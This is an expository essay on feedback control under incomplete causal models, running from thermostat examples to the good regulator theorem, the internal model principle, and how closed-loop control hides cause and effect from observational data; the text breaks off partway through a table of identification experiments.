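# Control with an incomplete causal model: what feedback can and cannot achieve

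## What a controller assumes about cause and effect

Control is the practice of acting on a system to keep some quantity where someone wants it. Engineers call the system the plant, whether it is a room, an aircraft, an economy or an AI model. The controller is the device, program or person that acts on it. Any controller rests on assumptions about what its actions cause. A thermostat, for example, works only because heaters warm rooms. These assumptions are never complete. In the mathematical survey *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, Guo notes that nearly every model only approximates the practical system it describes. Many controllers still work well with crude models, but others fail because of one small omission. Much of control theory is about telling these cases apart.

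When a controller keeps a room at 20 degrees, the heater's power is the input, meaning the quantity the controller sets to influence the plant. Cold weather, sunshine and a crowd of guests also change the temperature, and these are disturbances. The textbook *Introduction to Feedback Control Theory* distinguishes inputs from disturbances by whether the controller can manipulate the variable. A window's position is therefore an input if the controller runs a motor that opens it, and a disturbance if a guest opens it. A thermometer provides the measurement.

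The controller can choose its input using feedback or a forecast. With feedback, it uses measurements of what the plant has done so far, as a thermostat does, and the plant and controller together form a closed loop. A timer that turns on the boiler at six every morning acts on a crude forecast. A more refined version, called feedforward, measures a disturbance and cancels its predicted effect. For example, when a sensor on the outside wall detects a cold front, the controller turns up the heater before the room cools.

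Feedback cannot act as early as feedforward because, as the textbook chapter *Feedforward Design* points out, it needs an error first. But *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of teaching slides for chemical engineers, lists among the advantages of feedback that it corrects a deviation whatever the source and requires no mathematical model of the process. Feedforward corrects only for measured disturbances, and only as well as its model predicts their effects.

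### Observing a variable and setting it

A causal model describes which variables affect which, and how, in enough detail to predict what happens when something sets a variable from outside. Its simplest form is a graph. For the room, arrows run from heater power and outdoor temperature to room temperature. The arrows into a variable summarize an equation that gives its value as a function of its causes in the model.

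Setting a variable from outside is an intervention. To represent one, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) replaces the variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows into the variable and keeps the arrows out of it. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the same encyclopedia, defines an intervention as a suitably independent causal process, so a relay or a falling branch can intervene without a person being involved.

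Observing a value differs from setting it, because an observed value carries information about its own causes. In the records of a house with a thermostat, high heater power coincides with frost on the garden because cold weather produces both, but turning up the heater does not cause frost. Cold weather is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even though neither causes the other.

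The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman with an occasional potassium deficiency that makes her likely to eat bananas and, separately, likely to get a migraine. Her chance of a migraine is about 65 percent on days when she eats a banana and about 12 percent on other days. If something unrelated to her deficiency or migraines determines whether she eats a banana, the chance is 26 percent either way. Whether she ate a banana therefore helps predict a migraine, but avoiding bananas would not help prevent one.

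A controller sets its input, so it needs to know how interventions on that input affect the system. *Identifying Causal Structure in Dynamical Systems* (2020) points out that a control system can use its input to run experiments instead of relying on data it is given. But when a thermostat operates under feedback, the measured temperature determines the heater power. This adds an arrow into the input in the causal graph, so the logged inputs are not interventions in the strict sense.

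Control engineers use "causal system" for any system whose output depends only on past and present inputs. This is a much weaker idea than the one above, as *Learning by Doing* (2022) warns in comparing control with causal modelling. The standard causal graph also allows no loops, whereas a feedback system seems to be one. Labelling each variable with a time removes the conflict. The temperature now affects the heater now, which affects the temperature a minute later, and no arrow runs backwards in time.

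### The example equation

One equation is enough to show most of what matters:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + d(t)

Here x is the error, meaning the room's temperature minus the wanted one, so that x = −4 is a room four degrees too cold. The input u is heater power above or below the level that holds the room steady on an ordinary day. The number a gives the share of the present error that carries over to the next step, b gives the degrees that one unit of input adds, and d collects everything else. The feedback rule is

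u(t) = −k x(t)

where k is the gain, the strength of the controller's reaction to a given error. Putting the rule into the equation gives the closed loop:

x(t+1) = (a − bk) x(t) + d(t)

The controller changes the plant's behaviour only through the bracket. Errors shrink towards zero if the bracket lies between −1 and 1, and grow if it lies beyond those limits. The designer can therefore be wrong about a and b as long as the true value of the bracket stays between −1 and 1.

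With a = b = 1, k = 0.5 and d = 0, the bracket is 0.5, so the error halves at every step. A room that starts at −4 gets an input of 2 and moves to −2, then gets an input of 1 and moves to −1. After five steps it is an eighth of a degree too cold.

The rule used no information about what caused the first −4. A window might have been open, the boiler might have failed overnight, or the owner might have come home and turned the dial from 16 to 20. The number and the response are the same in each case. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) makes the same point about the thermostat's sensor, which cannot distinguish a nearby candle from a crowd in the room or warm weather outside.

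This indifference depends on the equation's assumption that the present error captures everything relevant about the past, which is only roughly true in a real room. After ten minutes with the window open, the air is cold but the walls are still warm. After a night without the boiler, the walls are cold too and will draw heat from the air for hours. The thermometer reads −4 both times, but the second room recovers more slowly. Feedback still works because it keeps responding as long as an error remains, whereas a plan computed from the first reading alone would supply too little heat.

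### Ways for the model to be incomplete

Suppose the designer chose k = 0.5 believing that a = b = 1, that nothing else affected the system, and that the heater acted immediately. The table shows six ways these assumptions could be wrong and the run that results from each, starting at −4.

| What the model has wrong | In the room | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A number | The radiator gives half the expected heat (b = 0.5) | −4, −3, −2.25, −1.69: the error still shrinks, more slowly |
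| A sign | Someone left a reversible heat pump in cooling mode (b = −1) | −4, −6, −9, −13.5: the error grows |
| An omitted delay | Heat reaches the room three steps late | −4 for three more steps, then up to +5, then down to −6, in widening swings |
| An unlisted disturbance | A draught takes away one degree at each step (d = −1) | −4, −3, −2.5, −2.25: the error settles at −2 |
| An unlisted side effect | The heater gives off fumes that nothing removes | −4, −2, −1, −0.5 as planned, while the fumes build up |
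| A structure that changes | Someone moves the thermometer to an unheated hall | The reading stays at −4 and the room gets two degrees hotter at every step |

Feedback works best in the case in the first row. In *Feedback*, Skogestad (2009) compared a feedforward controller with a feedback controller on a simulated plant that responded to the input at half or double the expected strength. At half strength, the feedforward controller made only half the needed correction. At double strength, it overcorrected, leaving an error as large as with no control but in the opposite direction. The feedback controller's response hardly changed in either case.

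*Feedforward Control under the Presence of Uncertainty* (Faanes and Skogestad, 2003) derives the general rule behind the feedforward result. When a controller inverts its model to cancel a disturbance, the fraction of the disturbance left over equals the relative error of the model. In the example equation, a controller that measures d and assumes a value b′ for b sets u = −d/b′, which leaves (1 − b/b′)d. If b′ is 1 and b is 0.5, half the disturbance remains. Feedback on the error has no such fixed leftover from a wrong b, because each new measurement shows how much error is left to correct.

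An unexpected delay harms feedback more than feedforward. Skogestad added delays to the same feedback loop, which responds in about one second. The loop still worked with a delay of one second, began to oscillate at two, and was unstable at three, meaning that its swings grew without limit. The delay barely affected the feedforward controller. As the third row of the table shows, the feedback controller keeps adding heat to correct an error that heat already on its way is about to remove. A model that gets the strength of an effect right but leaves out its timing can therefore be worse for feedback than one that gets the strength wrong by a factor of two.

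If a controller has the wrong sign for the effect of its action, every correction makes the error larger and leads to a bigger correction. If the sign is right, the controller may need to know little else. Skogestad takes as the founding case Harold Black's telephone amplifier of 1927, which added feedback to an unreliable amplifier of strength G, with a precise component of value K in the return path. The overall amplification is G/(1 + GK). With K = 0.1, an amplifier of strength 1,000 gives 9.90 and one of strength 2,000 gives 9.95, so doubling G changes the result by only half a percent. Skogestad remarks that the sign of G is really the only thing one has to know, provided G is large enough.

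The sign of an effect can change over time. *Feedforward Design* describes the drum of a steam boiler, where an operator must hold the water level steady. Opening the steam valve lowers the pressure, which creates extra bubbles and raises the level for a while, but the level eventually falls because water is leaving as steam. A controller that responds to the early rise cuts the water supply when the drum needs more.

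In the fourth row, feedback limits the effect of the draught but does not remove it. The room would otherwise lose a degree at every step forever, but with feedback it stops cooling at −2, where the remaining error produces exactly enough heat to balance the loss. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from a control textbook's website, states more generally that a response proportional to the error does not by itself force the error to zero. The usual remedy is integral action, which adds up past errors and keeps raising the input until the error is gone and, like the proportional rule, has no term for the draught.

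The last two rows show a different problem, in which the measurement no longer covers everything that matters. Suppose each unit of extra input leaves behind c units of fumes. With a = b = 1 and no disturbance, the inputs must add up to 4 to bring the room from −4 to zero, so any controller that reaches the target with this heater produces 4c units of fumes, whatever the value of k. Someone has to measure the fumes or find another way to heat the room.

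The moved thermometer is even harder for the controller to detect, since a reading stuck at −4 could equally mean a bitter cold spell. Every model is vulnerable in this way, because leaving out a variable does no harm only as long as that variable stays at a value that makes the equations true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, gives equations for a gas grill in which the flame depends on the gas and the igniter, and notes that they hold only if oxygen is present.

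### Parametric and structural error

Control theorists and philosophers of causation both have reason to distinguish parametric errors from structural ones. A model with a parametric error has the right variables and arrows but the wrong numbers, as in the example of the weak radiator. A model with a structural error lacks a variable, an arrow or a delay, or has an effect in the wrong direction. The graph helps to separate the two because it shows which variables depend on which, but not how strongly. Correcting the radiator's strength leaves the graph unchanged, whereas including the draught or the fumes means adding to it.

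A wrong sign has features of both parametric and structural errors. It changes only a number, from the designer's +1 to −1, and leaves the arrows in the causal diagram unchanged. It belongs with the structural errors because it makes the controller push the output away from its target. The division between parametric and structural errors also doesn't separate harmless mistakes from harmful ones. Feedback contains the effect of the draught, even though leaving it out of the model is a structural error, whereas a large enough parametric error in b can make the loop unstable.

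Guo also distinguishes information available before control starts, such as the radiator's rating or the physics of heat loss, from information that comes from the plant's behaviour once the controller is running. He credits the second kind with making it possible for feedback to reduce the effects of uncertainty. His definition of a feedback law reflects this by allowing the input at each moment to be any function of the measurements up to that moment. The rule u = −k x is about the simplest such function, as it uses only the latest reading. A more sophisticated law could compare each dose of heat with the warming that followed, calculate that b was 0.5, and double its gain.

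*Feedback and Uncertainty*, a later lecture by Guo (2019), describes a designer's imperfect knowledge of a plant as a set of possible plants. The controller has to work on all of them because the designer doesn't know in advance which one is real. For the room, the set might contain every plant with b between 0.5 and 2, a delay of up to two steps and a draught of up to one degree.

Given such a set, for which gaps in the model can some feedback rule keep the error bounded, and how small can it keep the error? How much does the rule slow correction, leave error uncorrected, or pass sensor noise on to the plant? For which gaps does feedback fail, either because the error grows or because the damage falls on something no one is measuring? Guo proved that for certain sets no feedback law works.

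## Deciding how much of a model one task requires

The thermostat's rule, u = −0.5x, contains one number and no description of walls, weather or heaters. The good regulator theorem, one of two results from the 1970s often said to prove that every successful controller contains a model, proves much less than its title implies. The other, the internal model principle, does require a model, but of the disturbance rather than the plant, and for many tasks a running total of the error is enough.

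### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that designers cannot avoid modelling. Their set-up has three variables: the state of the system (S), the regulator's action (R), and the outcome (Z), which S and R determine together. At an airport, S would include the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, R would be what happens in the control tower, and Z would be any resulting event, good or bad.

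The theorem also needs a measure of success. Conant and Ashby considered requiring the outcome to fall in a set of good outcomes, or keeping the average squared error small, but they settled on the entropy of the outcome:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Entropy measures spread, and is zero if the same outcome always occurs and largest if all outcomes are equally likely. Unlike an average error, it also works for outcomes that people can only sort into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl net. An optimal regulator is defined as one that makes H(Z) as small as possible.

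A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose half of all days are mild and half are frosty. On a mild day, the heater's low setting brings the room to 20 degrees and the high setting brings it to 24. On a frosty day, the low setting brings it to 16 and the high setting to 20. If a regulator chooses high on frosty days and tosses a coin on mild ones, the room is at 20 degrees three-quarters of the time and 24 degrees otherwise, so its temperature has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the regulator instead always chooses low on mild days, the room is always at 20 degrees and the entropy is zero.

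Conant and Ashby's lemma generalizes this. In any given state, all the actions an optimal regulator might take must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could more often take the one whose outcome was already at least as common overall, instead of the other. This would make the outcome probabilities more unequal, which always lowers the entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal.

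A regulator can satisfy the lemma and still act randomly. If the house has two identical heaters, tossing a coin to decide which one to run makes no difference to the temperature. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex and replace the coin toss with a fixed choice. The theorem proves only that the resulting regulator takes exactly one action in each state, so R = h(S) for some function h.

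### Why a function of the state is not yet a model

The rule u = −0.5x makes the heater's power a function of the room's temperature, but so does u = +0.5x, which drives the room away from its target. The property that the theorem derives therefore does not distinguish good regulators from bad ones. The function h may even assign the same action to every state, as in a room so well insulated that the heater can stay off all year, and an action that never varies carries no information about the system.

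Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and argue only that these are needlessly complicated. This concession contradicts the "every" in their title. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* and credit earlier blog posts by Baez and Wentworth with noticing the problem.

A deeper problem is that the proof describes the regulator by the probability of each action given the state S, which assumes that the action can depend on S directly. Using a model usually means using evidence to infer something hidden, and this regulator has nothing to infer. The measure of success is also odd, because a regulator that heats the room to 40 degrees every day gets the best possible score, an entropy of zero.

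Conant and Ashby's view of feedback explains some of this. They call correction by error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation", because it has to wait for an error. Their example is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Nerves in its skin detect the cold and trigger extra heat before its blood cools, and the brain centre that responds to cooler blood acts only as a reserve. They held that the theorem covers both arrangements, but they mainly had the first in mind, which is feedforward and needs an accurate model anyway.

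One repair of the theorem assumes that the regulator acts on evidence it can observe, such as a weather forecast, and aims for the best average result on some scale of value. If two forecasts imply the same probabilities for the actual weather, the regulator faces the same decision and gains nothing by treating them differently. The simplest optimal regulator's action therefore depends only on those probabilities. This result is better than the original theorem, but a lookup table from forecasts to heater settings would satisfy it without calculating any probabilities.

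To show that the regulator must store a model, the repaired theorem gives it information in two stages. The regulator first sees X, keeps a summary M, and loses access to X. It then receives Y, which determines the task, and chooses its action based on M and Y. The theorem assumes that the regulator does as well as possible on every task and that M holds no more information than this requires. It also assumes that the tasks are varied enough that whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for S, at least one task calls for different actions.

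Under these conditions, M is equivalent to the full set of probabilities for S given X. A summary must keep forecasts with different probabilities separate, because merging two of them would worsen the result on some task, but it doesn't need to distinguish forecasts with the same probabilities.

The condition about varied tasks is the one that matters for a thermostat. Suppose one forecast is for −5 degrees with wind and another is for −10 degrees without wind, and both call for the same heater setting. A controller that only has to keep the room at 20 degrees can store the setting and discard the rest. It would need to store the wind forecast only if it might later be given another task, such as deciding whether to open an awning. Results on agents with many tasks depend on this kind of variety, since with one fixed task the summary can be reduced to the action itself.

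### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

The internal model principle concerns a stricter goal, bringing the error to exactly zero. Suppose an oven adds one degree to the room at each step. With a = b = 1 and k = 0.5, the proportional rule leaves the room two degrees too warm, just as it left the draughty room two degrees too cold. The remaining error is 1/k degrees. Raising the gain k shrinks it, but the loop becomes unstable at k = 2, so the remaining error is always more than half a degree.

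Integral action removes this error. Here the running total of past errors, q, has a weight of 0.1:

q(t+1) = q(t) + x(t)

u(t) = −0.5 x(t) − 0.1 q(t)

If the total starts at zero when the error is 2, the next five errors are 2, 1.8, 1.5, 1.17 and 0.86. The error crosses zero at the tenth step, falls less than a tenth of a degree below it, and then approaches zero. The total settles at 10, which, after weighting, gives a steady input of −1.

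This works because the total can hold its value when there is no error. The proportional rule produces an input only while an error remains, so it can never hold an input of −1 at the target. Once x is zero, the total obeys q(t+1) = q(t), the same equation that a constant disturbance obeys, d(t+1) = d(t). The controller therefore contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance, and past errors have adjusted the copy to the size needed to cancel it. The copy doesn't include a, b or the fact that the disturbance comes from an oven.

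Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that a linear controller must meet two conditions to hold the error at zero even when the plant's parameters differ slightly from the designer's values. The controller must measure the quantity it regulates, and its feedback loop must contain a model of the process that generates the disturbances and any movements of the target. Wonham and Francis (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, extended the result to mildly nonlinear systems.

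The condition about errors in the plant's numbers is essential. A designer who knew that the oven adds exactly one degree could leave out the total and always subtract one unit of heat instead. This cancels the added degree if b = 1, but not if the heater has half its expected strength (b = 0.5). The table gives the long-run error for this controller and three others at both values of b.

| Controller | Constant disturbance of 1 | Disturbance growing by 0.05 a step |
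|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule alone | 2, or 4 with the weak heater | Grows without limit |
| Proportional rule and a fixed input of −1 | 0, or 2 with the weak heater | Grows without limit |
| Proportional rule and a running total | 0 with either heater | 0.5, or 1 with the weak heater |
| The same, and a running total of the total (weight 0.01) | 0 with either heater | 0 with either heater |

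With a running total, the heater's strength doesn't affect the final error against a constant disturbance. The total just climbs to 20 with the weak heater instead of 10. Against a growing disturbance, an error remains because the input has to drop by 0.05 at every step. With a weight of 0.1, the total must rise by 0.5 at every step, which it can do only if the error stays at 0.5. Halving the heater's strength doubles this error. A running total of the total removes the error for both heaters, because it can keep growing at a constant rate when the error is zero.

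The copy the loop needs depends on the disturbance. If the warmth of the sun rises and falls as a pure daily wave, the loop must contain an oscillator with a period of one day to cancel it exactly. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) shows that the controller needs a separate copy for each regulated quantity, so a house with three independently regulated rooms needs three running totals. Disturbances that die out by themselves need no copy. In the version of the principle in *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017), the controller only has to copy the unstable part of the generating process, meaning the part whose signals persist or grow. The same paper's proof uses only target signals, so a controller that follows a moving target needs the model even if nothing disturbs the plant.

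According to Wonham's *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018), feedback alone can reduce the error only by raising the gain. Adding an internal model removes the error at a moderate gain, but makes the controller more complex and specific to the signals it has to handle.

The principle tolerates error in the plant model but not in the disturbance model. *Approximate robust output regulation of boundary control systems* (2017) notes that the part of the controller containing the internal model can vary only in rather specific ways, because it must exactly reproduce the process that generates the disturbance. For example, a 25-hour oscillator would not fully cancel a 24-hour cycle. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) calls the requirement for an exact replica of the outside process unrealistic in practice, and describes integral control as historically the theory's clearest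 success. Integral control avoids most of the difficulty because it models the disturbance as a constant, which has no period or growth rate to estimate.

The principle applies only to perfect control, which many tasks do not require. A designer who can accept a small error does not need an exact copy. The proportional rule in the table keeps the room within two degrees without a model of the oven.

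### When an observer can say that a controller has a model

Wonham's 2018 paper restates the principle for plain sets and functions, so the system need not be linear. It assumes that the whole system settles down and that the error is then zero. It also assumes that, while the error stays zero, the controller receives no outside influence and one can infer the state of the outside process from the controller's state. Under these assumptions, the controller's behaviour at zero error is a faithful copy of the outside process, just as the running total at zero error behaves like a constant.

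Some such assumptions are unavoidable. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* points out that a system whose output is zero whatever happens to it contains no generator of disturbances. A perfectly insulated room, for example, stays at the same temperature through every cold spell without any model of the weather.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines when one self-running system models another. The smaller system models the larger if each state of the larger corresponds to a state of the smaller, every state of the smaller corresponds to at least one state of the larger, and the correspondence still holds as both systems move forward. In this sense, a 12-hour clock models a 24-hour clock. The time 15:00 corresponds to 3, and an hour later 16:00 corresponds to 4.

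Baltieri and colleagues then separate the assumptions behind the principle. Three of them are that nothing in the plant or controller affects the environment, that regulation succeeds permanently after some time, and that the controller then runs independently of the plant. Together, these imply that the settled controller models the entire closed loop, including itself. The usual proof also assumes that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system, and so concludes that the controller models the environment alone. Baltieri and colleagues find this extra assumption hard to justify in practice. The example does satisfy it, because a disturbance of 1 always ends with an error of 0 and a total of 10.

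The assumption that the settled controller ignores the plant is also strong. A thermostat that must hold a room within half a degree while people open and close doors has to keep reacting to the thermometer, so the theorem may not apply to it even if it does its job perfectly well.

The Bayesian reading applies the correspondence in reverse. Someone who sees 3 on the 12-hour clock can conclude that the 24-hour clock shows either 3:00 or 15:00, and an hour later that it shows either 4:00 or 16:00. Baltieri and colleagues treat such a set of possibilities as a belief, without assigning probabilities to its members. They prove that whenever one self-running system models another, these sets change as a consistent form of Bayesian filtering requires. Filtering means predicting a changing hidden quantity and correcting the prediction with each new measurement.

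In this case the correction does nothing. The person watching the 12-hour clock never has to look at the other clock, and a settled running total of 10 keeps matching a disturbance of 1 without new information from the thermometer. Baltieri and colleagues describe this as a rather simplistic form of filtering. This case also leaves out the most interesting stage of the example, when the total climbs from 0 to 10 and the readings do affect it.

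Virgo and colleagues weaken the claim to obtain a theorem that covers every successful regulator. Given an agent, an environment and a set of good joint states, they call the agent a good regulator if the good states contain a non-empty subset that the combined system never leaves once inside. An observer can then attribute a belief to the agent in each of its states, namely the set of environment states that occur alongside that agent state in the subset.

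These beliefs update consistently. Suppose an observer attributes to the agent the belief that the environment's state is in some set B. The agent's action and its next sensor reading rule out some of the states that could follow those in B. Because the combined system never leaves the group, every state that remains possible belongs to the belief attached to the agent's next state. That belief may be vaguer than the evidence allows, as if the agent had forgotten something, but it never excludes a state that the evidence leaves open. Virgo and colleagues also prove the converse, so the theorem adds no requirement beyond successful regulation.

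How much the agent appears to know depends on which group of states the observer picks. Suppose a thermostat follows the rule u = −0.5x under a constant disturbance of unknown size between −1 and 1, and any error of up to two degrees counts as good. An error that starts in this range stays in it. If the observer picks the whole range, a reading of 1 is compatible with every possible disturbance, so the thermostat appears to know nothing about the disturbance. But once the loop has settled, the error is always twice the disturbance. An observer who picks only these settled states can match a reading of 1 to a disturbance of exactly 0.5, so the same thermostat appears to know the disturbance precisely.

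Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence. In their sense, a model is partly the observer's choice, although the patterns that make the choice possible are real. Even a doorstop can be interpreted as having a model. It has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, and they call this interpretation trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose knowledge of a case changes with each clue and witness.

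Conant and Ashby concluded that designers should begin by building a model and that the brain must contain one. Virgo and colleagues reject the design advice because the theorem applies even to a doorstop, so it gives no reason to build a model. For the same reason, successful regulation is weak evidence that a system contains a detailed internal representation of its surroundings. Establishing that would require looking inside the system or testing it on other tasks.

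### What the designer of a single-task controller must know

For one task, the designer needs to know the form of the disturbances that matter. A running total of the error cancels any constant disturbance, whether it comes from an oven, a draught or a badly calibrated radiator, so the designer doesn't need to know its size or how many sources contribute to it. If the disturbance drifts or cycles, the designer must either add a model of that pattern or decide how much error to accept.

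The designer also needs to know enough about the plant to keep the loop stable. In the example with one running total and no delay, the designer assumed that b was 1, but the loop is stable for any true b between 0 and about 4.4. The designer therefore only needs to get the sign right and avoid greatly underestimating the heater's strength. Adding the second total narrows the range to roughly 0.27 to 4.4, so the loop is unstable if the heater has a fifth of its expected strength. A more elaborate model of the disturbance can thus require a better model of the plant.

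Within the stable range, much of the plant's behaviour is irrelevant. Paunonen and Pohjolainen found that whether a control law withstands a given set of plant errors depends only on how those errors alter the plant's response at the disturbance's frequencies. For a constant disturbance, the relevant response is the plant's eventual response to a steady input. To cancel the oven's heat, a designer must know that turning the heater down has a lasting effect and that the heater can be turned down far enough. Exactly how the temperature changes along the way matters only for stability and comfort.

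Finally, the designer must know that the sensor measures the quantity that matters. Integral action makes the moved thermometer from the earlier example more dangerous. With the reading stuck at −4, the running total falls by 4 at every step, which adds another 0.4 to the input each time. By the eleventh step, the controller is supplying six extra units of heat instead of two.

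## Learning cause and effect from a system already under control

An engineer who lacks a model of a plant would normally fit one to data. But most plants worth modelling already have a controller, often one that nobody can safely switch off, so feedback determined the input throughout the available records. Even years of such records can contain almost no information about the input's effects.

### How good control hides causes

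Suppose a thermostat holds a room at exactly 20 degrees all winter. The heater uses more power on cold days, but the room's temperature never changes, so the records show no relation between heater power and room temperature. They do show a close relation between heater power and the weather, even though the thermostat has no outdoor sensor.

Kennaway measured this effect in simulations in *When causation does not imply correlation*. In the simplest simulation, the controlled variable is the sum of the input and a smoothly varying random disturbance. The controller uses pure integral control, changing the input at a rate proportional to the error. It corrects an error in about a hundredth of a second, while the disturbance takes about a second to change much. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the disturbance varied 23 times as much as the controlled variable.

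| Pair of variables | Causal connection | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Input and controlled variable | Direct | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Direct | 0.043 |
| Input and disturbance | Only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

In runs of this length, correlations smaller than about 0.05 are indistinguishable from zero. The only strong correlation is therefore between the input and the disturbance, which have no direct connection. They are correlated because they must add up to nearly zero, so the input is almost exactly the disturbance with its sign reversed.

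Integral action is why the input and the controlled variable are uncorrelated. With the target at zero, the controlled variable is proportional to the input's rate of change. Multiplying the input by its rate of change and summing over the whole record gives half the net change in the input's square. This total stays bounded as the record gets longer, so the average product and the correlation both go to zero. Collecting more data or changing the gain does not restore the correlation.

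Measuring most of the disturbance helps little. In another run, Kennaway let the analyst observe a part of the disturbance that accounted for 90 percent of its variance. The sum of this part and the input correlated at only 0.132 with the controlled variable, whereas the sum of the full disturbance and the input would have correlated at exactly 1. The unobserved part was small, but it still varied seven times as much as the controlled variable.

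A passively stable system does not hide causes in this way. A ball in a bowl also resists a push, but it comes to rest at a distance from the bottom proportional to the push, so an observer can read the effect from its position.

### Faithfulness

Causal discovery methods try to infer a causal graph from correlations in observational data. They generally need two assumptions, the Markov condition and faithfulness. The Markov condition implies that two variables do not vary together if neither causes the other and they share no common cause. Faithfulness is roughly the converse. It requires that a correlation, with or without other variables held fixed, is zero only when the Markov condition forces it to be zero for that graph.

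A controller keeps adjusting the input to whatever value cancels the disturbance, so a cause can have no correlation with its effect. The usual defence of faithfulness fails here because it assumes that such exact cancellation would be a coincidence, with probability zero if the strengths of the influences were random.

The standard methods of Judea Pearl and of Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines assume faithfulness and exclude loops and changes over time. Kennaway checked several extensions of these methods against his simulations. A method by Voortman, Dash and Druzdzel handles changing systems with loops but still needs faithfulness, which its inventors note is false at equilibrium. Lacerda and colleagues allow loops, but only under a condition that excludes any variable that accumulates another, and therefore excludes integral action. Zhang and Spirtes showed how to detect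 some failures of faithfulness from data, provided that a weaker version of it holds. Kennaway's examples violate the weaker version too. Their data are faithful to a causal graph other than the real one, so an analyst can't tell from the data that faithfulness has failed.

His argument is about analysts who have only passive records and no causal graph to start from. Engineers who identify plants from closed-loop data usually assume the graph and estimate its parameters, which is an easier problem with known conditions for success. In biology and the social sciences, the analyst often doesn't know that a controller is present at all.

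Experiments can reveal a controller, but an experimenter who tries to set the controlled variable must overpower the controller, which puts the system in an unusual state, or the controller will cancel the attempt. For example, a candle near a thermostat leaves the temperature at the thermostat unchanged and cools the rest of the room. The Test for the Controlled Variable, which Kennaway takes from the psychologist William Powers, uses this cancellation to detect control. The experimenter applies a disturbance that ought to change some variable. If the variable hardly moves, a controller may be holding it steady, and whatever else changed to oppose the disturbance is probably that controller's action.

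### Friedman's thermostat

Economists face a version of this problem. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good one. He starts from the equation MV = Py, where M is the quantity of money, V is its velocity (how often people spend each dollar in a year), P is the price level and y is output.

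Velocity rose sharply in the 1990s, reached nearly 20 percent above its trend in 1997, and was back on trend by 2003. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, held money growth to 3.2 percent a year while velocity was rising and let it reach 7.5 percent a year while velocity was falling. Inflation stayed low and fairly steady throughout. An economist who looked only at money and inflation would see money growth more than double while inflation barely changed, and might conclude that money does not affect prices.

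Later economists, rather than Friedman's article, drew this lesson about correlation, often using the example of a driver who presses the accelerator on the way up each hill and eases off on the way down. The car's speed stays constant, so the pedal seems to have no effect on it. Beckworth used the example in the blog post *monetary policy analysis is hard* (2017) to explain why measured inflation expectations no longer helped forecast inflation. He quoted researchers who thought this was probably a side effect of the Federal Reserve's success in stabilizing those expectations.

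But the missing correlation does not prove that policy works. It would also be missing if the pedal were disconnected and the road were flat. With a car, a surveyor can settle the question by measuring the hills. Velocity is harder to measure independently, because economists calculate it as Py/M. If prices and output grow steadily for some unrelated reason while money growth slows, the calculated velocity has to rise. Friedman's figures fit his explanation, but distinguishing it from this alternative would require a measure of the disturbance that isn't calculated from money.

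### Two models that fit the same records

The room equation from earlier, x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + d(t), shows how complete the loss of information can be. Suppose a = b = 1, the thermostat follows u = −0.5x, and the disturbance is random, independent from step to step, with a standard deviation of one degree. The records then obey

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + d(t)

A second model has a = 0 and b = −1, so errors disappear by themselves within one step and the heater cools the room. Under the thermostat's rule, the bracket a − 0.5b is again 0.5. The two models therefore make the same prediction at every step, and no amount of data from this loop can distinguish between them.

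Any pair of numbers with a = 0.5 + 0.5b fits equally well. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) gave the general form of this example in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*. Because the input is a fixed multiple of the error, adding any multiple of the feedback rule to the plant's equation doesn't change the fit. They point out that knowing the controller's gain doesn't help.

An analyst would arrive at the second model by regressing each reading on the previous heater power alone. Since x = −2u in these records, x(t+1) = −u(t) + d(t). More heat comes before a colder room because the thermostat heats when the room is cold and removes only half the error in one step.

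According to this model, the best policy is to switch the controller off, which should reduce the typical error from 1.15 degrees to 1 degree. In the true plant, nothing would then correct the error, so it would follow a random walk, x(t+1) = x(t) + d(t). The error's typical size would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so after 100 steps the room would be about ten degrees from its target.

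Outside knowledge can distinguish between the models. If the physics of the room implies that a = 1, then b = 1 follows from the records. The fact that heaters warm rooms is enough to rule out the second model, but it leaves many others, such as a = 0.6 with b = 0.2.

An experiment can also separate them. If the engineer lowers the gain to 0.25, the first model predicts that three-quarters of each error will carry over to the next step, and the second predicts one quarter. A few dozen steps are enough to tell which is right. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the gain and add a known random variation v to the input:

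u(t) = −0.5 x(t) + v(t)

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + b v(t) + d(t)

Because v is independent of everything else, the room's average response to it gives b. The table compares the drawbacks of several such experiments. Experiments that change the gain use each of two values for half the steps. The last column lists the values of b that fit the original records and for which the room would remain stable during the experiment.

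| Experiment | Typical error, in degrees | Steps to estimate b with a standard error of 0.1 | Stable if b is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (gain 0.5) | 1.15 | No number is enough | Any value |
| Gain 0.5, then 0.25 | 1.15, then 1.51 | 3,800 | Between −6 and 2 |
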